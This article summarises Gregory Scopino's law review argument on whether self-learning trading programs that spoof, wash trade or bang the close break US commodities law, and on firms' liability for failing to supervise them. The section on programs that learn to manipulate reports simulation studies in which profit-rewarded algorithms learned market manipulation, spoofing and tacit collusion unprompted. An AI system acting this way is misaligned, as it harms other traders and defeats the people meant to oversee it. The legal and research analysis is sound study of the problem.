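# Gregory Scopino's "Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?"

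## The article, its author and the trading practices it concerns

*Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2016), by Gregory Scopino, is an article in the *Florida Law Review* about market manipulation by computer programs. Scopino mainly asks whether anyone has broken the law when a program trades heavily in the last moments of a session and moves the closing price of a futures contract (known as "banging the close"), though no human wanted it to. He answers that most of the offences US regulators use against market abuse could not be proved in such a case, because they require a guilty state of mind in a human. A registered firm could still be liable under Regulation 166.3 for failing to supervise the employees who run the program, because that rule appears to require only reasonable care.

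Scopino was then special counsel at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and other derivatives, and an adjunct professor at Cornell Law School. According to Georgetown Law, he began as a litigator at two New York firms, worked for a time on civil fraud and manipulation cases in the CFTC's Enforcement Division, and later moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the securities markets regulator. He wrote the article in a personal capacity, and its first page has a note that its conclusions are not those of the CFTC.

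Scopino summarised the article on a Columbia Law School blog on 12 June 2014, when it was still forthcoming. The journal's website lists it in volume 67, issue 1, for 2015 but dates it 1 January 2016, and the copy in the University of Florida's repository is also dated January 2016. Citations dated 2015 and 2016 refer to the same text, which describes the law and technology of 2014.

The title adapts that of Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), in which a bounty hunter measures suspects' emotional responses to identify androids. Scopino likens this to the CFTC's task, because many of its cases also depend on a suspect's state of mind.

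### Futures markets and the programs that trade on them

A futures contract is an agreement, usually traded on an exchange, to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. A refinery that needs crude oil in December can fix the price in June, and a speculator may take the other side, hoping to profit. Most traders close out their positions with an opposite trade before delivery. Businesses that never trade futures also use these prices to gauge supply and demand, so a false price can harm people outside the market.

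Most futures trading in the United States must take place on exchanges that the CFTC oversees, such as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Customers reach these exchanges through a futures commission merchant (FCM), a registered broker that takes their orders and carries their accounts. The Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) governs these markets, and the CFTC enforces it through civil cases. Brokers and several other kinds of professional must register with the CFTC, and only these registrants have a duty to supervise.

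An automated trading system (ATS) is software that decides when and how to place or cancel orders and sends them to an exchange without a human directing each one. Scopino also uses the industry's nickname, "algo bot". By early 2010, such systems accounted for over half the trading volume in several important product categories at CME Group, the company that owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Many of them engage in high-frequency trading, which means sending and cancelling orders faster than a person can react. Scopino cites estimates that people need 400 to 500 milliseconds to react to something they see, while the fastest firms could execute a trade in under 10 microseconds.

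An ATS is hard to watch because it is fast, but the legal difficulty comes from the ability of some systems to change their own strategies. A programmer's written instruction to buy heavily at the close is evidence of what the programmer wanted. A self-learning system, however, adjusts its trading in response to results and to the behaviour of other programs, so it may arrive at a tactic that nobody wrote. Scopino mentions one method, from the journalist Scott Patterson's book *Dark Pools* (2012), of running several algorithms at once, keeping those that earn the most and discarding the others. Unless someone had built in a check, selecting by profit alone would keep a tactic that distorted the closing price as readily as a legitimate one.

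The article's main example is Dagger, an ATS at Citigroup. Scopino quotes a 2010 article in *The Atlantic* that describes Dagger as searching more than 20 markets and large stores of past data for anomalies, and trading for the bank's clients. Citigroup's global head of algorithmic products told the magazine that Dagger was "self-learning" and that "the strategy keeps adjusting itself". This is thin evidence that a program could invent a form of manipulation, because an executive was describing the bank's own product, and a strategy that adjusts itself may only be re-estimating a few numbers as new prices arrive.

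Scopino does not accuse Dagger of anything. He also grants that in the CFTC's cases against high-frequency firms up to then, humans had apparently directed the abuse or had admitted doing so when they settled. A system that learned abusive trading on its own, as he imagines, was therefore still hypothetical in 2014. He relies largely on newspapers, popular books and CFTC documents for his description of the technology, so it reflects what was reported before 2015.

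### Spoofing, wash trading and banging the close

Three practices recur throughout the article. The examples below are invented, and all concern a contract for 1,000 barrels of crude oil trading at around $70 a barrel.

Under the CEA, spoofing means placing a bid or offer that the trader already intends to cancel before it can trade. Suppose the price is $70.02 a barrel and a trader bids for 10 contracts at $70.00. She then offers 500 contracts at $70.03, which she doesn't want to sell. Other traders take the large offer as a sign that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells her 10 contracts at $70.00. She cancels the offer and does the reverse, placing a false bid for 500 contracts at $70.01 until someone buys her 10 contracts at $70.04. She has made 4 cents on each of 10,000 barrels, or $400, at the expense of the two traders misled by her false orders. The same orders and cancellations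 would be lawful if she had wanted the large orders to trade and then changed her mind, as honest traders do when prices move.

Scopino treats spoofing as another name for "quote stuffing" or "order stuffing", since in each case a firm sends orders and cancels them before they can trade. He acknowledges in a footnote that some sources appear to separate the two. He quotes the market consultant David Lauer, who told a Senate hearing in 2012 that firms use stuffing to slow down a data feed and exploit slower participants. On that account, a stuffer profits from delays in the data other traders see, whereas a spoofer profits from their beliefs about supply and demand. The difference matters little to Scopino's argument about intent, but it would matter to anyone designing software to detect either practice.

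A wash trade is one in which the same party is in effect both buyer and seller, so no real risk changes hands. Suppose a firm wants to sell 50 contracts of 1,000 barrels each in a quiet market where independent traders last dealt at $70.00 a barrel. One account it controls sells 200 contracts to another at $70.05. The two positions cancel out, but the public record now shows a burst of trading at a higher price. Newcomers mistake this for real demand and buy the firm's 50 contracts at $70.05, earning it an extra 5 cents a barrel, or $2,500. People also use wash trades to shift money between accounts or to defer gains and losses for tax purposes.

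An ATS could produce the same record without any scheme. If a firm runs two programs with different strategies, one may happen to sell just as the other buys. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2013 that the agency was looking into signs of a "shocking" amount of wash trading by high-frequency firms. The volume alone cannot show how much of it was intentional.

Banging the close means trading heavily in the last moments of a session to move the closing price. It is usually profitable because the trader has another position that depends on that price. Suppose a trader has a contract with a bank that pays her more as Friday's closing oil price rises, based on one million barrels. In the last two minutes of trading on Friday, she buys 300 futures contracts at an average of $70.10 a barrel and drives the price from $70.00 to $70.20. The bank now owes her $200,000 more. If she resells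 the futures on Monday at $70.00, she loses 10 cents on each of 300,000 barrels, or $30,000, and is still $170,000 ahead. Her gain comes at the bank's expense, and others whose contracts settle at the closing price may also lose money.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers call a culpable state of mind "scienter", which under the CEA usually means intent or recklessness. Scopino places the possible requirements on a scale, from offences for which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant to those that require a particular purpose. Suppose a firm's self-learning ATS buys 300 contracts in the last two minutes of Friday's session and lifts the closing price by 20 cents. The firm profits because it holds a contract with a bank like the one just described. This mishap can illustrate every requirement on the scale.

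Under strict liability, a firm would be liable if the event occurred, whatever precautions it had taken. Scopino's example from futures law is the duty to register with the CFTC. A person who should have registered and did not is liable even if the omission was an oversight.

Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. The firm would be negligent if, for example, it neither tested the program's behaviour near the close nor capped the size of its late orders, and a careful firm would have done either. Scopino points out that negligence is strictly a standard of conduct, not a state of mind, so an operator who never imagined the danger can still be negligent. Courts have accepted negligence as sufficient under one of the CEA's bans on fraud, which applies to trading advisors and the operators of commodity funds.

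Recklessness is conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the actor was unaware of what they were doing. Suppose the program had done the same thing on the three previous Fridays, setting off an alert each time, and the supervisor had responded by switching the alerts off. Few would believe that the supervisor did not know. The courts Scopino quotes differ on whether awareness is necessary. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that a person can be reckless without knowing of a danger if it is so obvious that any reasonable person would have known of it. The Ninth Circuit, in a securities case, required "deliberate" or "conscious" recklessness and looked to the defendant's actual state of mind. A supervisor who never read the alerts might be reckless under the first test but not the second.

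An operator acts with intent when the act is deliberate. For example, the operator might instruct the program to buy 300 contracts in the last two minutes because the firm wants the contracts, knowing what kind of trading this is. Scopino finds that decisions under the CEA seldom analyse intent closely, partly because the defendants in most fraud cases were plainly lying. Some courts ask only whether the conduct was "intentional as opposed to accidental", which he considers a fairly low bar, and an evil motive is unnecessary. In his own reading, people act intentionally if they know what they are doing and understand what kind of act it is.

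Specific intent also requires an aim, as when the operator orders the 300 purchases to push up the closing price and collect from the bank. The regulator has to prove that aim as well as the purchases themselves, and a trader can nearly always offer some commercial reason for buying.

In the mishap as first described, nobody ordered what happened or ignored a warning about it. The people at the firm were at most careless, and most of the CEA's market-abuse offences require at least recklessness.

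### Scopino's related writings

The article belongs to a series on automated markets. *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed 'Pinging' and 'Front Running'*, which Scopino wrote in May 2014, summarises a companion article that the *Connecticut Law Review* published in 2015. "Pinging" means sending out quick orders, somewhat like sonar, to discover whether a large investor is about to trade, and then trading ahead of that investor. Many critics of pinging assumed that it was legal. Scopino argued that it resembles spoofing, wash trading and banging the close, at least where a firm cancels most of its pings, and that it arguably violates several existing provisions. The firm has chosen the tactic, and the doubt is whether the tactic is unlawful, which is almost the reverse of the legal problem in the Florida article.

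In *Preparing Financial Regulation for the Second Machine Age*, Scopino (2015) turned to programs that take over the work of brokers and advisors. He proposed that people who use an ATS and have direct access to an exchange should have to register with the CFTC, and that each ATS and algorithm should have its own identification. Wider registration would also support the Florida article's argument, because more firms would have the duty to supervise.

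Scopino reuses much of this work in *Algo Bots and the Law* (2020), a Cambridge University Press book that covers the whole of US derivatives regulation, including digital currencies and sudden market crashes. Its table of contents suggests that the book restates the article's thesis rather than revising it. One chapter follows the same progression from strict liability to specific intent. Another repeats the article's two headings on supervision and adds a section on the limitations of failure-to-supervise claims. The new section does not necessarily mean that Scopino has retreated from his position, since he had already conceded in the article that the supervision rule binds only registrants and gives injured traders no right to sue.

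The larger change in the book is to the remedies. For sudden crashes, it discusses insurance for robots and a market disruption fund, both of which could pay for damage without proof of intent. According to CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2021), Scopino would also regulate algo bots as a category of market participant, no different from the floor traders they replaced.

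## Why offences that require intent may not reach a self-learning program

Scopino first notes that federal statutes address their prohibitions to "persons", meaning human beings and business entities such as companies and partnerships. A trading program is neither, so the CFTC cannot charge it. He sets aside the debate over whether artificial intelligences ought to have legal personhood.

The law treats a company as a person, and under the CEA, whatever an employee or agent does within the scope of the job counts as the company's act. But a company can know only what its people know, so courts determine its state of mind by looking to the humans who acted for it. Some federal appeals courts look for the guilty mind in the individual who did the improper thing, while others combine the states of mind of several employees, an approach called collective or corporate scienter. Scopino considers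 this disagreement unimportant for his purposes because on either view the guilty mind has to come from humans.

Combining what different employees know could matter in a close case. Suppose an engineer knows that the firm's program has started buying heavily just before Friday's close, and a colleague on another desk knows that a bank will pay the firm more if the closing price rises. Neither fact is alarming alone. A court that combined them might decide that the firm had ignored an obvious danger, while a court that considered each employee separately would find carelessness at worst. But if nobody had noticed the late buying, a court would have only the colleague's knowledge of the payment to consider.

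Most of the CEA's market-abuse offences require at least recklessness. They therefore don't cover a program's trading if everyone who built, ran or oversaw the program was at most negligent, however closely the trading resembled a manipulator's. Scopino infers that banging the close would seem lawful when a program such as Citigroup's Dagger does it without being told to, unless some other rule applies.

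The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends on Scopino's stipulation that no human was worse than negligent. How often that would be true is a question of fact. A human trader who distorts a closing price by accident has not committed these offences either, so the law does not favour machines here. Scopino grants that regulators might have good reasons to punish only reckless or deliberate conduct. However, a person usually has such an accident only once, while a self-learning program that profits from a distorted close may do the same thing every week until somebody notices.

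### The offences one by one

The table applies the argument to each offence that Scopino considers.

| Offence | Provision | Required state of mind | Result if staff were at most negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | CEA sections 6(c) and 9(a)(2); Rule 180.2 | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | Fails |
| Wash trading | CEA section 4c(a)(1)–(2) | Intent to avoid real risk or price competition; possibly specific intent | Fails |
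| Spoofing | CEA section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Intent to cancel before execution; recklessness is not enough | Fails |
| Banging the close | CEA section 4c(a)(5)(B) | Intent or recklessness | Fails |
| Fraud-based manipulation | CEA section 6(c)(1); Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Fails |
| Violating bids and offers | CEA section 4c(a)(5)(A) | None (strict liability) | Could succeed, but the ban does not apply where a computer matches orders |

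Price manipulation is the oldest of these offences and the hardest to prove. The CFTC must show that the defendant could influence market prices, that an artificial price existed (one that does not reflect the basic forces of supply and demand), that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant specifically intended to cause it. Deliberate trading that happens to produce such a price is not enough. *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* (Canellos, Rangwala and colleagues, 2016) reports that between 1975 and 2010 the CFTC is believed to have won only one contested manipulation case at final judgment.

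That record helped to persuade Congress to add new offences in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. Some of these are easier to prove. For spoofing, as Canellos and colleagues explain, the CFTC need not show that the trader meant to move the market, and a single order can be enough. But the agency's 2013 guidance says that accidental, negligent or even reckless trading is not spoofing. Rule 180.1, which the CFTC modelled on the main anti-fraud rule for securities, covers recklessness and requires no effect on prices. When the CFTC adopted the rule, it said that the rule did not cover inadvertent mistakes or negligence, and it declined suggestions to add closer supervision of algorithmic trading.

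To prove wash trading, the CFTC must show that someone bought and sold the same contract, for the same delivery month, at the same or a similar price. It must also show that they intended from the outset to avoid genuine risk or price competition. Two programs at one firm that trade with each other by chance would meet the first requirement but not the second. Scopino cites the law professor Charles Pouncy, who warned in 1995 that a demanding test of intent can help wrongdoers, because they control the evidence of their own motives. This problem is worse when the trader is a program, because a firm that never asks why its program trades as it does creates little evidence that anyone understood the trading.

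The only offence with no mental element forbids buying above the lowest price on offer or selling below the highest bid. Futures exchanges now generally use computers that automatically match each order with the best price available, so this offence can hardly occur on them.

### Evidence from a program's design

Scopino states two limits on the argument. A human operator who recklessly controls or supervises a program could still face charges that require only recklessness, and no CFTC case up to 2014 had tested the gap.

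The CFTC alleged that Optiver, an Amsterdam-based trading company, used a rapid-fire tool nicknamed "The Hammer" to push oil prices in 2007. The agency had recordings of traders talking about "hammering" the price, and Optiver settled for $14 million in 2012. The complaint against Donald Wilson and his firm DRW also relied on what Wilson and the staff had said. Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, told a Senate committee in 2014 that such evidence was disappearing: "Algorithms don't brag on the phone that they just 'hammered the market'".

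Yet a program can provide evidence of intent. Its code, the instructions people gave its programmers, and the conditions they chose for cancelling orders may all reveal what they wanted. In an earlier wash-trading case that Scopino cites, the CFTC found that Gelber Group had directed a programmer to write software that automatically entered matching orders from two traders' computers. Economists also argue that one can infer intent from trading data by comparing the suspect's conduct with that of a trader simply seeking a profit in a competitive market.

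The criminal case against Coscia shows how far this reply can go. A grand jury indicted him in October 2014 for spoofing and commodities fraud. On 3 November 2015, after the first criminal trial for spoofing, a jury convicted him on all counts, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, where Judge Ripple (2017) set out the evidence.

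Coscia had commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger orders on the other. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once a large order began to fill or the small order had filled completely. A full cycle of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks in 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

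The trading records matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. One study found that 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times as large as the average trade, while the range for other participants was 0.91 to 2.64 times. Coscia had told the CFTC "That's just how it was programmed" when asked why the program cancelled large orders that were at risk of filling.

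Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished one trader's intent from another's. Ripple answered that the offence is placing an order while already intending to cancel it. A lawful trader may attach conditions to an order but wants it to trade if they are met, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. The jury could infer this from the evidence as a whole, even if no single item proved it.

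If a program had taught itself the same tactic, only part of this evidence would exist. The fill rates and cancellation times might look identical, but there would be no request for a decoy and no cancellation rules that a person had chosen. The records would describe the program's behaviour without showing what any human intended when it placed the orders. They would still matter once someone at the firm had read them, because on Scopino's reading of intent, a manager who recognised the pattern and left the program running would be much closer to Coscia than to an uninvolved bystander.

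### The programmer and the trader with a theory

Prosecutors had less success against a programmer whose customer did the trading. Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial, wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to spoof a popular stock-index future. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted Thakkar for conspiracy and for aiding and abetting spoofing. *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, recounts that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial for lack of evidence of any agreement with Sarao. The jury could not agree on the remaining counts, though ten of the twelve reportedly favoured acquittal.

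The central question in those counts was whether Thakkar knew what the software was for. Thakkar pointed out that he and Sarao had never met in person, and contended that Sarao had mentioned only a plan to keep orders at the back of the book, the queue of orders waiting to trade. Thakkar and Edge also did not share in Sarao's millions. Perkins Coie puts their fee at $24,000. The government decided against a retrial, and a judge permanently dismissed the case on 23 April 2019, according to the case record *USA v. Thakkar* on Law360, a legal news service. Prosecutors in the Coscia case had not charged Park, the programmer.

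Thakkar's case is the closest of these to a self-learning program, because Thakkar made the tool and Sarao traded with it. But Sarao was a human wrongdoer whose plans Thakkar might have known. If a program discovers spoofing after delivery, its developer has no human trader's plan to know about and no human spoofer to be charged with helping.

The case against Wilson and DRW failed for a different reason. Goelman, a former director of enforcement at the agency, explains in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC* that DRW held a large position in an interest-rate contract whose daily settlement price depended on bids during a 15-minute window. Wilson believed that the contract was priced too low. In the first half of 2011, DRW submitted more than 2,500 electronic bids in that window to raise the settlement price. None led to a trade, but they raised the value of the position by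 millions of dollars.

Judge Richard Sullivan heard the case without a jury in December 2016 and ruled for the defendants on 30 November 2018, as Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard* (2018) reports. Nobody disputed that DRW had meant to move the price. Sullivan held that the CFTC had not shown that the higher price was artificial, and he gave weight to DRW's willingness to trade at the prices it bid. The law firm Bracewell's *Bring Out Your Dead!* quotes the finding that the agency "failed to prove that Defendants intended to cause artificial prices".

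DRW's bids came from people with a theory about the right price, so the decision leaves open how a court would treat a case in which no human wanted the price to move. But even if a court could close the gap Scopino identifies by attributing a program's aims to its owner, the decision shows that the CFTC would still have to prove that the resulting price was artificial to win a price-manipulation case. The court did not consider the newer offences for which recklessness is enough, because the conduct predated the relevant Dodd-Frank provisions.

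### Programs that learn to manipulate

No program devised the abuse in any of these cases. The evidence that one could comes from simulated markets. Takanobu Mizuta's *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate strategies, keeps the successful ones and recombines them. This is a more elaborate version of the selection by profit that Scopino had described. The algorithm learned in an artificial market where its own trades affected the price. Mizuta did not tell it to manipulate the market, but it arrived at manipulation as its best strategy.

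David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) came closer to a specific offence. Byrd put a hand-written spoofing program in a simulated market and trained a second program to recognise the spoofer's pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a program that learned by trial and error and was rewarded only for profit. It learned to spoof on its own. When Byrd changed its rewards to discourage behaviour that the detector recognised as spoofing, the program avoided spoofing and remained profitable, although it would have earned more by spoofing.

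In a more recent paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated several informed speculators, each controlled by its own learning algorithm. Without any agreement or communication, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high. Collusion is not among the offences in the table, but it raises the same difficulty because the harmful pattern appears without anyone planning it.

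These experiments show that the conduct Scopino imagined is possible, but not that it is common. In each, the researchers decided how the simulated market would respond, and spoofing is profitable only if other traders react to orders that have been displayed but not filled. Real traders do react, as the losses of Coscia's counterparties showed. A program that trains only on recorded prices cannot discover by trial and error that its orders move the market, because those prices do not respond to its orders. The danger is greater with a program that learns in a simulation that responds to its orders, or that continues to learn while trading with real money.

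### Whether ignoring the warnings is reckless

Such findings might weaken Scopino's central assumption. In 2014 a firm could plausibly have said that it never imagined a program could teach itself to spoof. A firm that now deploys a profit-seeking program without checking for this does so despite published warnings, and a regulator could argue that its conduct is more than negligent.

The argument is strongest in courts that ask whether the danger was obvious. Scopino quotes one federal appeals court's definition of recklessness as an "egregious refusal to see the obvious, or to investigate the doubtful". A developer whose test runs showed large orders that almost never filled, and who released the program without investigating further, would fit that description well. The argument is weaker where the regulator must prove that the defendant actually knew of the danger, because a paper can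 exist without anyone at the firm having read it.

A general warning may not satisfy either test, because a few simulations do not establish that a particular program was likely to manipulate anything in its own market and under its own order limits. Much would depend on what other firms do. A firm that neither tests for spoofing nor caps late orders looks reckless if most others do both, but its omission is harder to call an extreme departure from ordinary care if few do.

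Success on this point would make it possible to pursue only two of the offences in the table, banging the close and fraud-based manipulation. Goelman notes that a court in a 2015 case against Kraft, the food company, read Rule 180.1, which covers fraud-based manipulation, as requiring some kind of deception. The same court accepted that buying wheat futures without meaning to take delivery could deceive the market by signalling false demand, so a program's misleading orders might qualify. Spoofing, the offence that Byrd's program learned to imitate, would still require proof that a human intended the orders to be cancelled.

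## Holding the firm liable for poor supervision

Regulation 166.3 allows the CFTC to charge a registrant with poor supervision without proving what anyone intended. A registrant must "diligently supervise" how its partners, officers, employees and agents handle trading accounts, and everything else they do "relating to its business as a Commission registrant". The duty applies to registered firms, including brokers, trading advisors and fund operators, and to registered individuals who supervise others. It covers a trading program only through the staff who build, run and watch it, because the program itself is not a partner, officer, employee or agent.

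When the CFTC adopted the rule in 1978, it rejected a draft that listed specific requirements and chose a general duty instead. Scopino points out that this lets the agency bring cases over failures that no detailed rule mentions.

### Two ways to breach the rule

A registrant breaches the rule if its supervisory system is inadequate or if it does not follow an adequate system diligently. A system may be inadequate if it never requires anyone to review the cancelled orders of the firm's program. If it requires a daily review and the reviewer skips it for a month, the system may be adequate, but the firm has not followed it.

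The CFTC does not have to prove an underlying offence such as spoofing. It has taken this position since the early 1990s, although a 1994 decision limited it to "appropriate circumstances". An underlying offence is still useful evidence if a diligent firm should have caught it, because of its nature or because it kept happening. But when the CFTC proposed the rule, it accepted that an employee's wrongdoing does not necessarily show poor supervision.

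### How Scopino infers a negligence standard

Scopino acknowledged in the 2014 summary that no decision under Regulation 166.3 states that negligence is enough for liability. He infers the negligence standard from how the CFTC and the courts have reasoned.

They have rejected strict liability. In a 1991 case, for instance, a supervisor escaped liability for a misrepresentation that the supervisor had not known about. They also generally don't look for a guilty state of mind. As in negligence cases, they tend to consider whether the firm should have noticed the wrongdoing, or would have noticed it with a better system, and whether it ignored "red flags". In a 1995 case against Murlas Commodities, the firm had failed to prevent a substantial number of violations, but the CFTC declined to infer poor supervision because the violations had occurred over two years and made up a small part of the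 firm's business.

Other sources support this inference. A similar CFTC rule for swap dealers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 23.602 Diligent supervision* (2025), expressly requires a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, and the CFTC uses decisions under Regulation 166.3 as a guide to that rule. Pantano, Kumar and Klock, lawyers who defend firms against the CFTC, reach much the same standard in *The Duty of Diligent Supervision* (2017). They take "diligent" to mean earnest and careful effort, and stress that nobody can supervise perfectly.

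Scopino's "reasonably prudent registrant" is a more demanding version of the reasonable person, a hypothetical firm that knows its trade and has read the CFTC's guidance, staff advisories and explanations of its rules. A firm therefore cannot excuse itself by saying nobody there had read an official warning. Scopino lists only official documents, so it is less clear that a prudent registrant must also know of academic experiments in which programs learned to spoof.

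The standard could also be applied harshly in hindsight. Scopino himself expects that after a serious mishap the CFTC will usually find "sufficient rope with which to hang the registrant", perhaps in an old staff report or the firm's own compliance manual.

### Cases about software and risk controls

In several of Scopino's precedents, a firm's software was at fault. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Open E Cry LLC* (2012) concerned a broker whose trading software displayed profits and losses on Russian ruble futures at a tenth of their true size. On the night of 3 June 2010, a customer, Marat Yunusov, exploited the error by trading against an account he controlled at another broker. He made more than $7 million in that account and apparently planned to leave Open E Cry with the matching loss.

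In about seven hours, Yunusov traded more than three times the daily volume of Open E Cry's entire business. The firm's monitoring software could have emailed its risk staff about unusual volume, but nobody had set it up to. The firm said it had told the night staff to switch on an alert for orders of 25 contracts or more. None had done so, and they missed 205 such orders. Nightly reports had also shown the pricing error for seven months. Open E Cry had designed its supervisory system badly and followed it badly, and it paid $250,000.

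Two cases against foreign-exchange dealers are closer to Scopino's problem, because the dealers' own platforms harmed customers. Prices often move between when a customer places an order and when the dealer fills it, which traders call slippage. FXCM's customers bore the cost when the price moved against them but did not benefit when it moved in their favour. According to the CFTC's *Forex Capital Markets LLC Ordered to Pay More Than $14.2 Million* (2011), this practice cost them about $8.26 million over two and a half years. FXCM had to repay that sum and pay a $6 million penalty.

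FXDD's platform filled an order at the original price if the market had moved more than two pips (a pip is a small standard unit of price) in the firm's favour, but if it had moved that far in the customer's favour, the platform rejected the order and quoted a worse price. The CFTC (2013) ordered FXDD to repay $1,828,261 and pay a $914,131 penalty.

The CFTC did not accuse either dealer of fraud, and Scopino suggests that intent may have been too hard to prove. Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in the FXCM case that the agency could no longer assume there were no violations "absent a person holding the smoking gun". Still, the slippage settings were fixed, and anyone at the firm could have looked them up. A self-learning program may have no setting for spoofing, so its supervisors would have to recognise the tactic from the orders it places.

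The broker FCStone let the two owners of one account build up more than 2.5 million option contracts that they could not afford to keep. It had to take over the account and lost about $127 million, and the CFTC (2013) fined it $1.5 million for inadequate risk controls. Scopino uses the case, which did not involve trading software, to show how freely the CFTC reads the rule. To support its view of what FCStone should have done, the agency cited old rule releases and a 2001 staff report on the dangers of large positions in thinly traded markets.

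### LFG and the trades that were not wash sales

The most important precedent for Scopino's theory is the CFTC's August 2001 settlement with the Chicago broker LFG. LFG handled orders from two Japanese firms, Excellent and Core, which pooled their customers' trades in omnibus accounts. Day after day, the firms sent orders to buy and sell the same combinations of grain futures. Each account bought and sold roughly equal numbers of contracts for each delivery month, which looked like wash trading.

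The CFTC concluded that the trades apparently were not wash sales, but it still held LFG at fault because the orders were so unusual that the broker should have asked about them. LFG had no written procedures for monitoring such accounts and had made nobody responsible for it. If a broker can be liable for ignoring lawful trades that look like wash sales, it could presumably be liable for ignoring a program's orders that look like spoofing, even if no human intended to spoof.

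The trading was not innocent, however. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Excellent USA, Inc. and John F. Gallwas* (2002) explains that Excellent and Core charged customers the full deposit for each trade, then combined the orders into spreads, for which the American broker required smaller deposits, and kept the difference. A Japanese court convicted Core's principals of cheating customers. Gallwas, who ran the small American firm that passed the orders to LFG, paid $65,000 and lost his registration for six months. The LFG case shows that the CFTC need not prove the offence that the trading resembled, but not that the agency would pursue a firm when nobody had done anything wrong.

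### Why a court might disagree

All these cases settled. Open E Cry, Excellent USA and Gallwas, for example, neither admitted nor denied the findings. A firm may settle because a trial would cost more than the penalty, so a settlement is weak evidence that a court would accept the CFTC's reading of the rule. Scopino concedes that a court might not let the agency derive a duty from scattered documents, as the CFTC did with FCStone. He also concedes that most Regulation 166.3 decisions involved an underlying violation, and that the CFTC might struggle to win a contested case without one.

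Pantano and colleagues make the more basic objection that the rule covers only the parts of a firm's business that involve customers. They base this on the CFTC's 1978 description of the rule's purpose, which was to protect customers by having other officials in the firm review employees' dealings with them. A futures broker's dealings with customers consist mainly of taking orders and the money that secures them. On this reading, a program that trades a broker's own money would fall outside the rule. Pantano and colleagues also argue that a broker has no duty to supervise its customers' business, which would make it harder to hold a broker responsible for a customer's program.

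Scopino relies instead on the rule's broad language about "all other activities", which the CFTC has applied to trading by a firm's own staff. In one settlement, the CFTC (2017) ordered Logista, an oil-trading firm in Houston, to pay $250,000 for supervision failures connected with a former employee's spoofing on a foreign exchange. FindKnowDo's *CPO/CTA Charged for Failing to Prevent "Disruptive" Trading* describes a $400,000 settlement with a fund manager over disorderly trading and weak controls. These cases favour Scopino's reading, but they are also settlements, so the objection remains open.

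### An example: a program that starts to spoof

Suppose a registered trading advisor uses a self-learning program to trade crude oil futures for its clients. After four uneventful months, the program begins offering 400 contracts at a time and cancelling the offers within half a second, while its small orders to buy 10 contracts fill. It does this for six weeks before an exchange calls. Starkweather and Nelken (2019), in *Artificial Intent*, ask who would be responsible if a trading model began to spoof independently of its intended design. Under Regulation 166.3, the CFTC would have to show that:

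- the advisor was a registrant, and running the program was part of its business as one;
- its employees or agents built, ran or monitored the program, so that the firm had to supervise their work;
- the firm had no adequate system for catching such trading, or had one and did not follow it;
- a reasonably prudent registrant would have done better.

The CFTC would not have to prove that anyone intended to cancel the orders, or that the price became artificial. The orders would be its best evidence. If the firm never compared how often its large and small orders filled, the CFTC could argue that its supervisory system was inadequate. If the firm had an alert for this pattern and the responsible employee dismissed 30 warnings, the charge would be much easier to prove. The charge would be hardest to defend against if a manager had understood the problem and left the program running, as in an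 earlier case against the broker Vision. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Fines FCM for Failing to Diligently Supervise Its Employees*, Vision took six months to correct a software error it had already discovered.

The advisor could defend itself with records showing that its staff tested the program in a simulated market that reacted to its orders, limited the size of its orders, and gave a named person the authority to switch it off. The records might also show that someone noticed the cancellations on the second day and investigated. Scopino accepts that a firm could be diligent if it looked into suspicious trading and found that the trading had not harmed the market. If the firm found spoofing, the obvious next step would be to stop the program promptly.

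A careful firm could still miss the problem. Starkweather and Nelken imagine two programs that learn to cooperate, so that surveillance software examining either one alone detects nothing suspicious. If the best surveillance then in use would have missed the pattern, the advisor was probably not negligent, and Regulation 166.3 would not apply. Scopino's theory covers some conduct that offences requiring intent do not, but it does not make a firm liable for everything its program does.

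### Limits and proposed remedies

Regulation 166.3 applies only to registrants, so it does not cover a firm that trades its own money through a broker and does not need to register. In that case, the CFTC could act only against the broker. Exchanges also have supervision rules. FIA's *Supervise This!* (2023), a presentation by the futures industry's trade association, notes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires any party doing business there to supervise its employees and agents. ICE Futures U.S. has a similar rule that expressly includes activities associated with automated trading systems. But the exchanges enforce these rules themselves, so the rules do not extend the CFTC's supervision rule to unregistered firms.

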